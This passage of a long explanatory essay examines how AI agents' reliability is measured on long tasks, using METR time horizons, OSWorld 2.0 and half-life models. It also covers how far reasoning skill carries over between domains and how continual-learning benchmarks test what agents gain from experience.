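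The same arithmetic could partly explain the Apple result. If half of the attempts with eight disks had gone wrong by move 40, the models were getting about 98.3% of moves right, and at that rate only about 1% of attempts would reach move 255. A constant error rate would therefore look like a sudden collapse. But it can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't predict that attempts with ten disks would tend to last longer before the first mistake, as they did.

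GPT-5's accuracy per step on its lift problem must have been well above 99%. At 99%, a plan of 1,729 steps would come out right about once in 35 million attempts.

### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They first timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, which ranged from a second to 16 hours. Each model then attempted each task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fitted a curve to the results:

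P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% success rate, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, a model would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

A 60-minute horizon means that the task would take a person an hour. The agent may finish it in five minutes or run all night.

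The horizons have grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The abstract of METR's original paper attributes the growth mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes", along with better reasoning and use of tools. Greater reliability would be expected to lengthen the horizons, because errors compound over many steps.

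By then the test was running out of hard tasks. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the longest tasks in the set and few were left to show where it would start to fail. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the figure was "at least 16 hours".

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), citing a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, so they are best treated as approximate.

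### Why 80% is so much harder than 50%

A model that succeeds half the time is of limited use to anyone who can't easily tell its successes from its failures. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, makes this complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and argues that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliability at all. METR also publishes a much shorter horizon for 80% success, which Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts at about four hours for Mythos Preview.

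How much shorter should it be? The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of doing one day's work correctly has a 25% chance of doing two days' work correctly. The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% chance of success on tasks of about 14 minutes.

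Ord thought that a constant failure rate would be indirect evidence that tasks consist of many steps, all of which must succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. People succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. They may have been better than agents at repairing their mistakes, but Ord notes that a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce the same pattern.

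Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit the half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 289 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes under that assumption. The measured value was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Some of the gap may be noise, since the uncertainty range for the 50% horizon extended beyond 20 hours.

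The rest has two natural explanations. The agent may become less likely to fail as it proceeds, perhaps because the main risk is choosing a wrong approach at the start. Or the time a task takes a human may be a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. Suppose the agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within each task, but averaged over all the tasks, its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes and its 50% horizon about 97 minutes, nearly five times as long. The gap is this wide because, as tasks get longer, the agent soon starts failing the hard ones but still completes most of the easy ones.

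Ord leaned towards the first explanation in February 2026, when he wrote that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve can't support that conclusion. Any curve of METR's form with a β of 1 or less could come either from tasks that each have a constant failure rate or from tasks on which the failure rate rises.

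Running the same task more than once can help show whether an agent fails at random or on particular tasks. If an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks, and the tasks are equally hard for it, two attempts at the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both attempts will succeed 50% of the time. METR's data are closer to the second case than one might expect. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which a model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, against about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

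Using such repeated attempts, Zhao found no clear evidence in any of the main analyses that failure becomes less likely during a task. For the five strongest models in the older data, including Opus 4.5, the estimates pointed towards a rising failure rate. In the newer data, this rise disappeared for every leading model when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues. Nobody has checked this assumption, and longer tasks may be harder per minute. To settle the matter, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

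For now, the second explanation looks more likely for Opus 4.5. Its horizon at 80% success was 27 minutes probably because it couldn't do some quite short tasks, not because it became less likely to fail as it worked. This makes a time horizon a less useful guide to which tasks an agent can do unsupervised. An employee who reliably does four-hour jobs can nearly always do half-hour ones of the same kind, but an agent may fail a particular half-hour job every time.

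### A task that is half done

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has agents carry out 108 office and professional tasks on a desktop computer. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim back travel expenses through an old web portal. It must follow a guide to the company's rules, match receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and find the employee's details in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email changes what the claim should include. The agent can resolve one discrepancy only by asking the user, who is played by another model.

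Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints. The full-completion score counts only tasks on which the agent meets every checkpoint, while the partial score also gives credit for incomplete tasks. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that a completed task earns the maximum partial score.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score | Average score on unfinished tasks |
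|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

The two scores can rank models differently. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial credit but completes fewer tasks. GPT-5.5 also does almost as well as Opus 4.8 on the tasks that neither finishes, so nearly all of the difference between those two models comes from how often they finish. Which score matters depends on the use. A half-edited video may save its owner some time, but an expense claim with every field filled in correctly and no receipts attached won't be reimbursed.

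Mixing up the two kinds of score is more misleading when comparing different tests. Opus 4.8 fully completes 83.5% of tasks on a checked version of the original OSWorld, where tasks take people about two minutes. Its full-completion score is 63 points lower on the longer tasks, but the drop looks like only 29 points if 83.5% is compared with 54.8%. Even two full-completion scores may not be comparable. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports results on the same tasks for an agent that can also type commands directly to the operating system, whereas the main published results come mostly from agents that click through the screen.

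The checkpoint results also don't fit p^n, which assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. An agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints independently 54.8% of the time would almost never complete a task. Opus 4.8 completes a fifth of them because its successes and failures cluster, so it does well throughout some tasks and fails many checkpoints together in others. This pattern would arise if missing a single fact, such as the email that changes the claim, made the agent fail every checkpoint that depended on it.

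*OSWorld 2.0* traces most failures to information of that sort. The agents could click and write code well enough, but they dropped conditions the user had stated, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them, even though they left about four tasks in five unfinished. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps.

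The models also did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models that XLANG Lab compared by task length completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 reached a 50% success rate even on the shorter tasks, although METR had already estimated a 12-hour time horizon for the older Opus 4.6. A time horizon describes a model's performance on a particular kind of task, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) lists the narrow range of its tasks as an important limitation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since the OSWorld 2.0 results came out in June, so the scores are probably out of date.

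### What the task-setter has already done

In the block problem, someone had already listed the possible states, the permitted actions and the goal. METR's tasks are less neatly defined, but someone still chose the problem, gathered the files and decided what would count as success before the agent began working on its own.

METR has been open about how its tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin quotes its list of differences in *Against the METR graph*. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments. No other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. The lack of penalties matters to anyone considering giving an agent real work, because an agent that deletes the wrong folder in a test can often try something else, but one that emails the wrong customer can't take the email back.

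Automatic scoring probably overstates the models' ability in a second way. Reinforcement learning also needs a program that can check answers, so developers can give their models plenty of practice on the kinds of tasks METR can score. A horizon measured on such tasks may grow faster than the models' ability at work whose quality nobody can judge immediately.

The November update included some work of that kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and most people would also fail to design a test that METR's specialists wanted to use. Still, the same models'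 time horizons on checkable tasks have reached a working week, so their weaker results here are hard to attribute to a lack of general ability or stamina.

Naam finds a similar gap in figures from inside the AI companies. The 80% horizons on everyday research work are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and nine at Google. Part of that gap arises because METR times generally skilled people who are new to the task. A specialist who already knows the project may do the same work up to ten times as fast, so a job that counts as three hours on METR's scale could count as 20 minutes in the company's own records.

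## Whether skill learned in one domain carries over to another

If developers mostly train their models on tasks that a program can check, the models' ability at everything else depends on how far that training carries over. Skill transfers when practice in one domain improves performance in another. Breadth alone doesn't show transfer, because an assistant trained on both carpentry and sewing may have learned each separately. Breadth can also mean applying a known method to a problem unlike its usual examples. A pianist does this when she learns Portuguese verbs the way she learns a difficult bar of music, by slowing down and repeating the hardest part.

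Assistants can sometimes apply a method in this way, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with the disguised warehouse puzzle. Transfer is harder to observe in a finished assistant because its developer trained it on many domains. Researchers therefore take a small open model, train it further in one domain and test it in others.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights fresh from pretraining. They trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by fine-tuning on solutions that a larger model had written out in full. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Scores are in percent:

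| Test | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Questions about planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

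Both copies of the model became much better at mathematics. The copy trained with reinforcement learning also improved on every other test, while the fine-tuned copy got worse at coding and scored 27 points lower on following instructions.

Some of these changes probably have little to do with reasoning. A model fresh from pretraining often fails to answer in the form a test expects. The rise from 10.7% to 65.4% on planning questions is easier to explain if practising algebra taught the model to finish with a clear answer than if it taught the model to plan. The fall to 2.3% on invented facts may have happened because the model got worse at answering in the expected form.

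To compare models, Huan and colleagues calculate a Transferability Index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain in other domains) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

The copy trained by reinforcement learning has an index of about 80 on the other reasoning tests, but this would be about 15 without the planning questions. The raw scores are a better guide than the index, which divides by the gain in mathematics and so is inflated when that gain is small. Another fine-tuned copy, which gained less than five points in mathematics, has an index of 742.

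Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing open models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other domains. The models developed with reinforcement learning did better than the fine-tuned ones. Later work suggests that this contrast does not always hold. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that scores in other domains can fall early in fine-tuning and then recover and improve, so researchers who end an experiment too soon may mistake a temporary drop for lasting damage. Scores in other domains rose when the training data contained good written solutions and fell when the solutions were poor. As the models got better at reasoning, they also became less safe.

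Transfer also depends on the starting model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 using the same mathematics data. On many tests outside mathematics, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions. This is a reason for caution about the field's findings, because so many of its experiments use Qwen models.

### Domains that need their own practice

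In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six domains: mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting what code will do without running it). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on one domain at a time, using 3,000 problems from each.

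Practice in other domains raised the model's mathematics, coding and science scores, but its logic, simulation and table scores rose mainly when it practised those tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already covered the first group heavily, so almost any reasoning practice drew out abilities the model already had, whereas it had to learn the other skills directly. This remains a hypothesis because they did not measure how much of each domain the pretraining data contained. But it fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning carried a skill into a new context only if pretraining had included a little of that context.

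It also fits another of their results: practice in other domains readily raised scores on easy mathematics and coding tests, but raised scores on competition problems much less. The carry-over was strongest where the model could nearly do the task already. If practice on puzzles only teaches a model to work carefully, its mathematics score can rise without its learning any mathematics. Similarly, a pupil who learns to check her work in one subject may get better marks in all of them. A useful habit has arguably carried over, though it hasn't taught her the content of the other subjects.

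*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) offers some evidence of a deeper effect. After pretraining, a model with 7 billion weights practised only logic puzzles. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. This share would not have risen so much if the model had only become better at choosing among solutions it already found occasionally. The most likely explanation is that puzzles and mathematics share some operations, such as trying a possibility and abandoning it when it leads to a contradiction.

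Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes models that learned to pick the best of several proposed answers. Training on mathematics made them better at picking computer code, but training on code barely improved their picks in mathematics. This may be because faulty code can pass its tests, which makes the training signal less reliable.

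*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports broader gains, although among more closely related tasks. After training only to predict how a computer's command line would respond to an agent's actions, its model scored 14 points higher on that task and nearly 12 points higher on predicting the results of web searches. The gains in other domains appeared within the first ten training steps, which suggests that the model already contained much of the relevant knowledge.

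### The general factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in exactly the same order on both. For pairs from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, the median was still 0.68. Psychologists found a similar pattern in people's test scores more than a century ago and called what the tests have in common the general factor.

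To calculate such a factor for AI models, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to the same average and spread, then look for the weights that make a weighted total differ as much as possible from model to model:

g_m = Σ w_b · z_mb

Here z_mb is model m's rescaled score on benchmark b, and w_b is that benchmark's weight. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always make the total vary more. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this total captures about half of all the variation in the scores, and every weight is positive. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a related method to analyze only the variation that the benchmarks share. Across 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of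 that shared variation.

Epoch AI's published index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, builds on a curve that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted to scores from 179 models:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and an α of 2, GPT-4 would score 50% and GPT-5 about 89%. The formula assumes that one number can represent a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true, but the formula predicts most scores fairly well.

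None of this shows that skill carries over. If a company releases a new model every year and each time buys more training problems in both law and chemistry, its models' scores in the two subjects will rise together and correlate almost perfectly, even if the law problems never helped with chemistry. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives all the scores, while in the "contingent" world, developers work on each skill separately because customers want them all.

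Zhu tried to remove the effect of time by adjusting every benchmark for the models' release dates. The largest factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to be sure that it really fell. We can't tell from either number which of Epoch AI's two worlds we are in. Newer models may have more real general ability, which the adjustment would also remove. Among models released in the same month, those from richer companies may do better at everything because those companies paid for more training of every kind.

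A smaller pattern in Epoch AI's data is weak evidence for the contingent world. After overall capability, the largest difference between models is one Epoch AI calls "Claudiness". Claude models from 2024 and 2025 did better than expected on tasks for agents and worse on vision and some advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that work did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

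### Whether reasoning needs knowledge and exact checking

ARC Prize takes a stricter view of transfer in *ARC-AGI-3*, arguing that reasoning models can automate any domain where the underlying model knows enough and its answers can be checked exactly. ARC Prize infers that a model's ability to reason depends on its knowledge, and calls this strange because a person's ability doesn't. But success in these domains doesn't prove that models fail elsewhere, so the claim also needs testing in domains where the model lacks knowledge or its answers can't be checked exactly.

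The results from Cheng and colleagues give some support to the knowledge condition, because their models needed direct practice in the less familiar domains. The best evidence against it is GPT-6 Astra's later success at ARC Prize's own games. Unless OpenAI had trained Astra on many similar games, it was reasoning far outside any domain it knew.

The contrast with people is also overstated, because people can fail to apply the same logic in a different setting. In an experiment published in 1982 by the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox, people chose which of four cards to turn over to check whether a rule held. Hardly anyone chose correctly when the rule linked letters to numbers. About three-quarters did when the rule had the same logic but required beer drinkers to be over 19.

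In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) directly tested the other condition, exact checking. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 requests each. One copy was trained on mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another was trained on open-ended chat requests that had no answer key, and its answers were scored by a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response.

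| Practice | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, exact checking | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Chat practice improved mathematics and coding almost as much as mathematics practice did. Yin and colleagues sorted the mathematics errors and found that mistakes in reasoning had fallen from 26.6% of answers to 20%, so the gain wasn't just from tidier formatting. This means a model can improve at reasoning without exact feedback, at least at this scale.

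Training on questions whose answers can be checked exactly also carried over to chat, but only partly. More of this training didn't help, and a model trained on 46 times as many such questions still scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to explaining why models that handle week-long checkable tasks designed no tests that METR's staff wanted to use.

The chat scores should be read with caution because they come from another language model choosing between pairs of answers. Training with a reward model based on people's preferences is likely to produce the qualities that such a judge favours. Pleasing a reader is also easier to reward than being right about philosophy or experimental design, where a quick preference may be a poor guide to quality. Training therefore doesn't require exact checking, but it probably requires some way to tell good work from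 bad.

Results on professional work are harder to interpret because developers may have trained their models for it separately. Zhu found that a model's average score on the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in four tests of professional and agent tasks, including GDPval, which rates models by comparison instead of against an answer key. Models that are good at checkable tasks are therefore usually good at professional work too.

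### From familiar games to new ones

Games allow a similar experiment outside mathematics and text, because an agent can train in some games and be tested in others. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that Google DeepMind built on Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. DeepMind trained it in seven commercial games and three research environments, mostly on recordings of people playing. It then tested the agent in Minecraft and in ASKA, a Viking survival game from 2024, neither of which was part of that training.

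In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, such as mining coal or fighting zombies, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, did so in two. SIMA 1 had also practised in many games but wasn't built on Gemini, so practice alone didn't carry over well. General knowledge alone wasn't enough either. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. Practice probably taught SIMA 2 how to move and use menus, while Gemini supplied knowledge of what zombies and campfires are.

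People with gaming experience who had never played these games succeeded at their first attempt on about 19% of a selection of Minecraft tasks and 32% of ASKA tasks. DeepMind concludes that its agent's initial ability in a new game is approaching a person's, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. The players often failed because they ran out of time, and they learned so quickly that DeepMind could no longer treat them as newcomers after two or three tasks.

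The new games were also similar to the training games. ASKA involves gathering, crafting and building, as several of the training games do, and it shares its Viking survival theme with one of them, Valheim. Other experiments used games that were even more alike. *Odysseus* (2026) reports that an agent trained on five levels of Super Mario Land also improved at Super Mario Bros. *GameWAM* (2026) moved an agent from Minecraft to VoxeLibre, a similar game, and explicitly makes no claim of broad transfer. These results are good evidence that control skills carry over between related games, but much weaker evidence that they carry over to games with unfamiliar rules.

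Training a model on games can improve or harm its other abilities. *GlyphBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning on arcade games improved a model's answers to mathematical and academic questions with pictures. But SIMA 2 scored 15% lower in mathematics, 20% lower in science and 8% lower in coding than the original Gemini model, even though DeepMind had mixed ordinary pretraining data into the training to prevent such losses. DeepMind calls the losses minor, which understates the drop in science.

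### Where a jagged profile comes from

Partial transfer helps explain why a model can be excellent at one task and very bad at another that people find no harder. Cheng and colleagues tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-weight model that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics. It scored 47.5% on a demanding American mathematics contest but only 0.5% on zebra puzzles, in which clues such as "the doctor lives next to the red house" determine who lives where. Cheng and colleagues' own model of the same size, trained on all six domains, scored 34.9% on the contest and 45.2% on the puzzles. The two models differ in other ways, and the near-zero score may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. Still, a person who can solve contest mathematics could normally make a start on a zebra puzzle.

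A model's skills start to become uneven in pretraining, because people have written far more about some subjects than others. Developers then choose tasks for reinforcement learning, and they have good reason to prefer tasks that a program can check and customers will pay for. Practice on these tasks carries over only partly to others, so the model improves more at the tasks developers chose than at those they neglected.

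Extra practice in one domain can lower ability in another. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics problems instead of a mixture, its score on a mathematics contest rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on a basic coding test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's models tended to show the reverse. They treat this as weak evidence that the companies had optimised for different things.

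ARC Prize objects to the phrase "jagged intelligence" because it thinks models are still bound to the tasks they were trained on. Uneven training can indeed produce uneven performance without any unevenness in intelligence itself. But ARC Prize overstates the case, since training on chat and training on puzzles each improved performance in mathematics.

Developers can also fill the gaps by adding tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on all six domains together did about as well in each domain as a model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. Yin and colleagues replaced half of the mathematics problems with chat requests, using the same reward model for both, and the mathematics score barely changed. Epoch AI sees no obvious limit to this approach, but notes that in a contingent world developers would have to pay for each improvement separately. An assistant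 built this way could match people at every task its developers included and still fail at tasks they overlooked.

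## Learning from experience after training

A new employee also arrives with gaps in her training, but she fills many of them on the job. By her third week in a shoe shop, she knows that one supplier's sizes run small and that the owner's "soon" means "before lunch". An agent that has handled a thousand returns for the same shop may lack both facts, because its weights haven't changed and each session starts without information from earlier ones unless the harness has saved it. The agent may handle every return correctly but work out the sizing problem from scratch each time, without getting any faster.

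Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means getting better through experience after training while keeping earlier abilities. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, put it in a formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is the information the harness stores outside them, e is the latest experience, and U is the procedure that updates θ and s. If a job changes neither θ nor s, the assistant has learned nothing from it.

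### Context, notes and weights

The simplest way to change s is to leave every past job in the context, where the model can reread the exact details, but this gets expensive. If each return adds 5,000 tokens, 200 returns fill a million-token context. By then the model has processed about 100 million tokens, compared with one million if it had treated each return separately. Providers charge less for text the model has recently processed, which reduces the bill, but the harness still has to drop or summarise something to make room for the next return.

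The other way is to save short notes outside the model, as assistants' memory features do. Some systems also build a skill library of written procedures or small programs that the agent can reuse. Reading notes takes little compute, but the model must predict what will matter later, and the search must find the right note when it is needed. A wrong note can also keep causing mistakes. If two customers with wide feet return the same boot, the agent may record that the boot runs small and give bad advice for months.

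Changing θ means training the model further on its experience. The lesson then takes up no space in the context, and nobody has to put it into words. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the drawbacks as the need for training equipment, a new round of quality and safety checks after every update, and the risk of catastrophic forgetting. If a company serves the same weights to everyone, training on one shop's experience would also mix that shop's quirks into every customer's assistant. To avoid this, the company would have to keep separate weights, or at least a separate add-on, for each shop.

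### Why new training can erase old skills

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by later training. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to a number, then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly lost the first, which doesn't usually happen to children learning to add.

The network forgets because training adjusts each weight to reduce the error on the current examples, without counting the error on older ones. Suppose a single weight should be 1 for an old task and 3 for a new one. Training on both together would settle near 2, while training on the new task alone moves the weight to 3 and ruins performance on the old task. A model with billions of weights probably has some setting that suits both tasks, but training only on the new task doesn't favor that setting over ones that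 suit the new task alone.

One remedy adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most before:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is a weight's old value, Fᵢ estimates how important that weight was to earlier tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger λ protects earlier learning more but leaves the model less free to learn the new task. A second remedy, replay, mixes old examples into the new training. Replay helps, but Google's game-playing SIMA 2 still became worse at science after training of this kind.

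Models trained with newer methods forget less. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught new facts to a small model. Its score on an older set of questions fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 11% when they changed just the few memory entries most specific to the new facts. Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, put a worked example in a model's context, then trained the same model to respond as well without it. They report that a model trained this way could learn several skills one after another without losing the earlier ones.

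Some companies already update a model's weights based on how people use it, but for narrow purposes. In 2025, the makers of the code editor Cursor described retraining its autocomplete model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. All users share that model, so it learns what programmers generally want rather than how a particular team works. The three main benchmarks of continual learning published in 2026 have so far been used to test only systems with frozen weights, so their results can't show whether updating weights would work better than keeping notes or using a long context.

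### Measuring what experience adds

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) introduced six sequences of 12 to 120 related problems, covering programming, databases, medical studies, radio signals, sales forecasts and poker. Each sequence has hidden regularities that a model can't know from its training but can discover while working through the problems.

In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score for a correct answer is the fraction of those 15 it didn't use. An agent that remembers that the "vrf" column marks verified purchases may need one query for a question that would otherwise take two or three. Halfway through, the database changes, and some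 of what the agent has learned becomes false.

A high score could come from learning or from being good at strange databases in the first place. To separate the two, Asawa and colleagues run each system once with its experience carried forward and once with a fresh start on every problem. They then calculate

gain = (r_experienced − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

where r is the average score and r_max is the highest possible one. The gain is the share of the available room for improvement that experience fills. The following numbers are invented and assume that both systems answer every question correctly:

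| System | Queries per question, fresh | Score, fresh | Queries per question, experienced | Score, experienced | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.80 | 2.7 | 0.82 | 10% |
| B | 10.5 | 0.30 | 6.3 | 0.58 | 40% |

A would be well ahead of B in an ordinary ranking, but experience reduced the number of queries A needed by only a tenth, compared with two-fifths for B. An employer hiring for a week would do better with A. The choice is less obvious over a year, because B might keep improving.

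Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory system. These six compare methods on the same two models:

| How the system keeps experience | Model | Score | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
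| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |

A score of 0% means matching GPT-5.4 when it starts fresh each time, and 100% is the maximum. With a notepad, the model rewrites its own notes as it goes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE updates a playbook after every problem.

Plain context scored highest with both models, so the paper's main finding is that it beats dedicated memory systems. The finding is weaker for gain, where Mem0 matched plain context on GPT-5.4, and the margins of error were 6 to 9 points. The best method also depended on the task. Mem0 gained more than plain context on databases and programming, perhaps because a single remembered fact can save several steps. Plain context gained nearly twice as much as Mem0 on radio signals, where the agent has to build a map from 90 separate scans.

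Taking notes can greatly reduce a model's winnings at poker. Over 120 hands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) when it treated every hand as its first, 340 with plain context, and only 115 with its own notes. Its opponents changed their style of play several times, so a note that was right about one opponent may have cost it money against the next.

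Agents also often failed to use what they had already seen. In the medical sequence, an agent with a notepad had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The current study lacked the necessary measurements for 28 groups, but the agent's notes contained relevant evidence from earlier studies. The agent decided that those groups belonged to another study and gave all 28 the same estimate. In a furniture-sales sequence, an agent concluded from one round of feedback that its forecast for a bed frame was too high, so it predicted flat sales for five years. After the next round, it predicted growth of about 16% a year for the same bed frame.

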